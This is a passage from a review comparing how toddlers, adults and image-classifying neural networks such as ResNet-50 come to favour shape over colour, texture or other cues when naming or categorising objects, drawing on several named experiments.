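| Which is also a "Patoo"? | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Which is of the same kind? | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Which goes with this? | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Expected from guessing | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Asking about kinds produced the same preference for shape as giving a name. In another experiment, three-year-olds learned a fact about one object and had to say which other object it applied to. On average, they chose by shape 2.7 times out of four when the fact was relevant to the object's kind, such as which factory made it, and 2.0 times when it was not, such as that it was a birthday present.

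These results count against the idea that only a name triggers the shape bias. They are weaker evidence about where the bias comes from, as Diesendruck and Bloom acknowledge. Their two-year-olds averaged two years and eight months, so they could have learned the link from nouns and then applied it more widely. The training study with 17-month-olds is better evidence on origins because it shows that experience with names can create the bias. The two accounts are compatible if children learn from words that shape indicates kind.

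### Networks on the same task

Ritter and colleagues gave their Inception networks a version of this task, using photographs of objects from earlier experiments with children. One trained network matched by shape rather than colour in 68% of trials. Early in training, 15 networks matched by shape in about 45% of trials on average, so the preference for shape developed as they learned from ImageNet.

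On a second set of pictures from the web, the first network chose the shape match 97% of the time. In one example, it could match a silver tuning fork with either a black tuning fork or a silver guitar capo. Two tuning forks share more than an outline, so the 97% probably overstates the effect of shape alone.

Toddlers know far fewer words than ImageNet has labelled pictures, so Feinman and Lake trained a small CNN on a small set of drawn objects whose names depended only on shape, as in the experiment with 17-month-olds. They tested it on objects with new shapes, colours and textures. Before training, it chose the shape match 38% of the time, the colour match 42% and the texture match 20%. After training on eight categories with six examples each, it chose the shape match 75% of the time.

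When the names depended on colour instead, the network chose by colour 73% of the time after only six pictures, three from each of two categories. It had needed 48 pictures to acquire a shape bias. The experiment shows that a network can learn to generalise by shape from a few names, but only when colour does not predict those names.

The researchers also trained 20 networks on a mixture in which 60% of the names referred to shape, 20% to colour and 20% to texture, roughly as in a child's early vocabulary. Networks whose shape choices increased more also tended to learn more shape names, with a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.81 for the eight toddlers.

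Tartaglini and colleagues tested whether networks match objects by shape or by texture, using stylized images with reduced background texture. One network had been trained without labels on video from a camera worn on one child's head. With a white background, it chose shape in 70% to 80% of trials, and a ResNet-50 trained without labels on ImageNet did so in close to 100%. So a network can match objects by shape without having learned any names, which the word-learning account does not predict.

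Some of that preference came from overlapping outlines, as the earlier results for untrained networks showed. Tartaglini and colleagues also made 256 unfamiliar objects from 16 simple shapes and 16 textures, and placed them at random positions. With these images, an untrained ResNet-50 chose shape about half the time, as expected by chance. Networks trained on ImageNet labels or captions chose shape more often than untrained networks of the same design, so training made them more sensitive to the shapes of new objects.

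### People and networks learning redundant cues

Children in the word-learning task see one example and have to guess which cue matters. The feature-blindness experiments of Malhotra and colleagues are more like the diagonal training sets, because people and networks learned new categories from many examples in which two cues predicted the label.

Each picture contained 30 to 55 coloured patches, arranged in five bars. The arrangement of the bars was the shape, and each of five categories had its own. The second cue differed between experiments:

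- a patch of a certain colour at a certain place
- the colour of one bar
- the average size of the patches
- the colour of the whole figure

Twenty-five people took part in each experiment. They saw 300 training pictures for one second each, guessed the category and learned whether they were right. The network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on 2,000 of the new pictures until it stopped improving.

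Test pictures showed both cues paired as in training, the two cues in conflict, shape alone, or the second cue alone. The table summarises accuracy when both cues had been perfectly reliable in training. Shape answers count as correct for conflict pictures. Guessing would give 20% accuracy.

| Learner and second cue | Both cues | Conflict | Shape alone | Second cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: patch, bar or patch size | High | High | High | 20–24% |
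| People: whole colour | 89% | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| ResNet-50: patch, bar or patch size | High | Chance or below | Above chance | High |
| ResNet-50: whole colour | High | Chance or below | Chance | High |

People learned shape and apparently nothing about the patch, the bar or the patch size. ResNet-50 learned something about shape in those experiments but followed the other cue when the two pointed to different labels.

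The results were different for the colour of the whole figure. The averages were intermediate because they combined 12 people who relied mainly on shape with 13 who relied mainly on colour. The preferred cue therefore differed from person to person, whereas Scimeca and colleagues' networks followed colour with nearly every seed.

Malhotra and colleagues also calculated what a learner without any preference would do. This learner counts how often each value of a cue appears in a category and estimates

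Pr(value k | category) = (N_k + 1) ÷ Σ_v (N_v + 1)

where N_k is the count for value k and the sum runs over all possible values. It multiplies the estimates for the separate cues to find the most probable category. Suppose each cue has five values and the learner has seen 60 pictures per category. The right value for a category then has a probability of 61/65, or 0.94, and any other value 1/65, or 0.015. If shape points to category 1 and colour to category 2, both products are 0.94 × 0.015, so the learner is torn equally between them. It would also do well with either cue alone. Neither people nor ResNet-50 behaved like this.

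### When shape is less reliable or absent

The researchers then removed the shape from 20% of the training pictures, while the second cue remained perfectly reliable. People still ignored the patch, the bar and the patch size, scoring 18% to 24% on those cues alone. ResNet-50 now relied almost entirely on the second cue. With whole colour as the second cue, seven of 25 people relied on shape, compared with 12 in the other group, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

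A ResNet-50 pretrained on Stylized-ImageNet used shape more when both cues were equally reliable. It still followed the other cue when that cue was more reliable, even when the researchers froze 49 of its 50 layers. The frozen layers must therefore have kept enough information about the other cues for the last layer to use.

Malhotra and colleagues removed shape from every picture to test whether it had simply distracted people. Ten people tried to learn each remaining cue. They reached 98.7% accuracy with overall colour and 52.4% with patch size, but only 21.5% with the colour of a bar and 17.5% with the patch. ResNet-50 learned all four cues. Telling other participants which cue to use, showing them examples and giving them three seconds per picture hardly helped.

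People could see the patches, since in a separate check they remembered the position of a highlighted patch and pointed to it accurately in another picture. The researchers suggest that the task is hard on memory, because a person has to remember five colours and compare them across many pictures to discover which bar matters.

However, the comparison is uneven. ResNet-50 went through the pictures many more times than people did. The researchers acknowledge that some people might switch to patch size with much more practice, so the experiments show what people readily learn rather than the limit of what they could learn. A pilot had also confirmed that most people could learn the five shapes within 300 trials, but the other cues did not have to meet this requirement.

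### Children and altered images

Young children already share adults' strong preference for shape on stylized images. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) tested 52 children aged 4 to 15 and three adults on 240 of these images, mixed with ordinary photographs. Each image appeared for 300 milliseconds, and participants pointed to one of 16 icons on a sheet. The youngest group, aged four to six, had a shape-bias score of 88%, and all age groups scored between about 88% and 97%. Critics of the adult experiment think the same kind of icons may have nudged participants towards shape.

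Another 94 children saw photographs with random black and white pixels or with warped detail. The youngest recognised fewer objects than adults even in undamaged photographs, largely because they did badly on a few categories such as clocks, of which they recognised 36% and adults 97%. Relative to accuracy on undamaged photographs, though, their accuracy on damaged ones fell only slightly more than adults' did.

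Children and adults also tended to fail on the same noisy photographs. Error consistency averaged 0.36 between age groups, compared with 0.13 between networks and people.

Huber and colleagues used eye fixations to estimate how much visual experience this robustness requires. If every fixation counts as a new image, 13- to 15-year-olds have seen about 779 million images. The one network with similar robustness had processed 7.2 billion during training, including repeats. People therefore seem to need less data, although the comparison is rough because a fixation is not equivalent to a training photograph. This does not show that people are born with a shape preference, because even the four-year-olds had years of experience with objects and names.

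### Vision, experience or the question?

Children in the naming experiments can see colour and material, and they choose differently when asked a different question, so their preference for shape cannot be due to poor access to those cues. But the question asked cannot explain why adults failed to learn the colour of a bar after the experimenter had told them to look for it.

How a network compares with children depends on which question the children were asked. Ritter et al. and Tartaglini et al. measured which pictures a network represents as similar. This is more like asking a child what "goes with" an object than asking for another dax, and children show no reliable shape preference on the "goes with" question. A network that scores 50% on a similarity test may therefore be closer to children than the usual comparison with their naming choices suggests.

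Experience is the best-supported explanation of how the naming preference begins, because training 17-month-olds changed how they extended new names. *Beyond the Shape of Things* reports that infants can also learn to extend nouns by an object's function. It suggests that shape normally comes first because a child can see it at once, while a function is visible only when someone uses the object. If experience is the main cause, better training data should bring networks closer to people, as Lu and colleagues' simulation of infant vision did on the stylized images.

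The senses a learner relies on may influence which cue it comes to favour. Van der Zee, Zulch and Mills (2012), in *Word Generalization by a Dog (Canis familiaris)*, gave a version of the dax task to a border collie that knew dozens of object names. After brief training, the dog extended a new name to objects of similar size, but after weeks with the named object, it extended the name to objects of similar texture. Dogs explore objects with their mouths, which may make size and texture more noticeable to them. A study of one dog cannot establish this explanation, but it does show that learning many names doesn't always lead to a shape bias.

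Limits on memory and attention explain more about which cues adults use to learn new categories than experience alone does. They explain why people failed to learn a patch or a bar even without a competing shape, but easily learned the colour of a whole figure. Networks do not share these limits, so training them on images that reward shape does not necessarily make them ignore the cues that people ignore. Even the ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet learned to classify by small coloured details that people could not learn to use.
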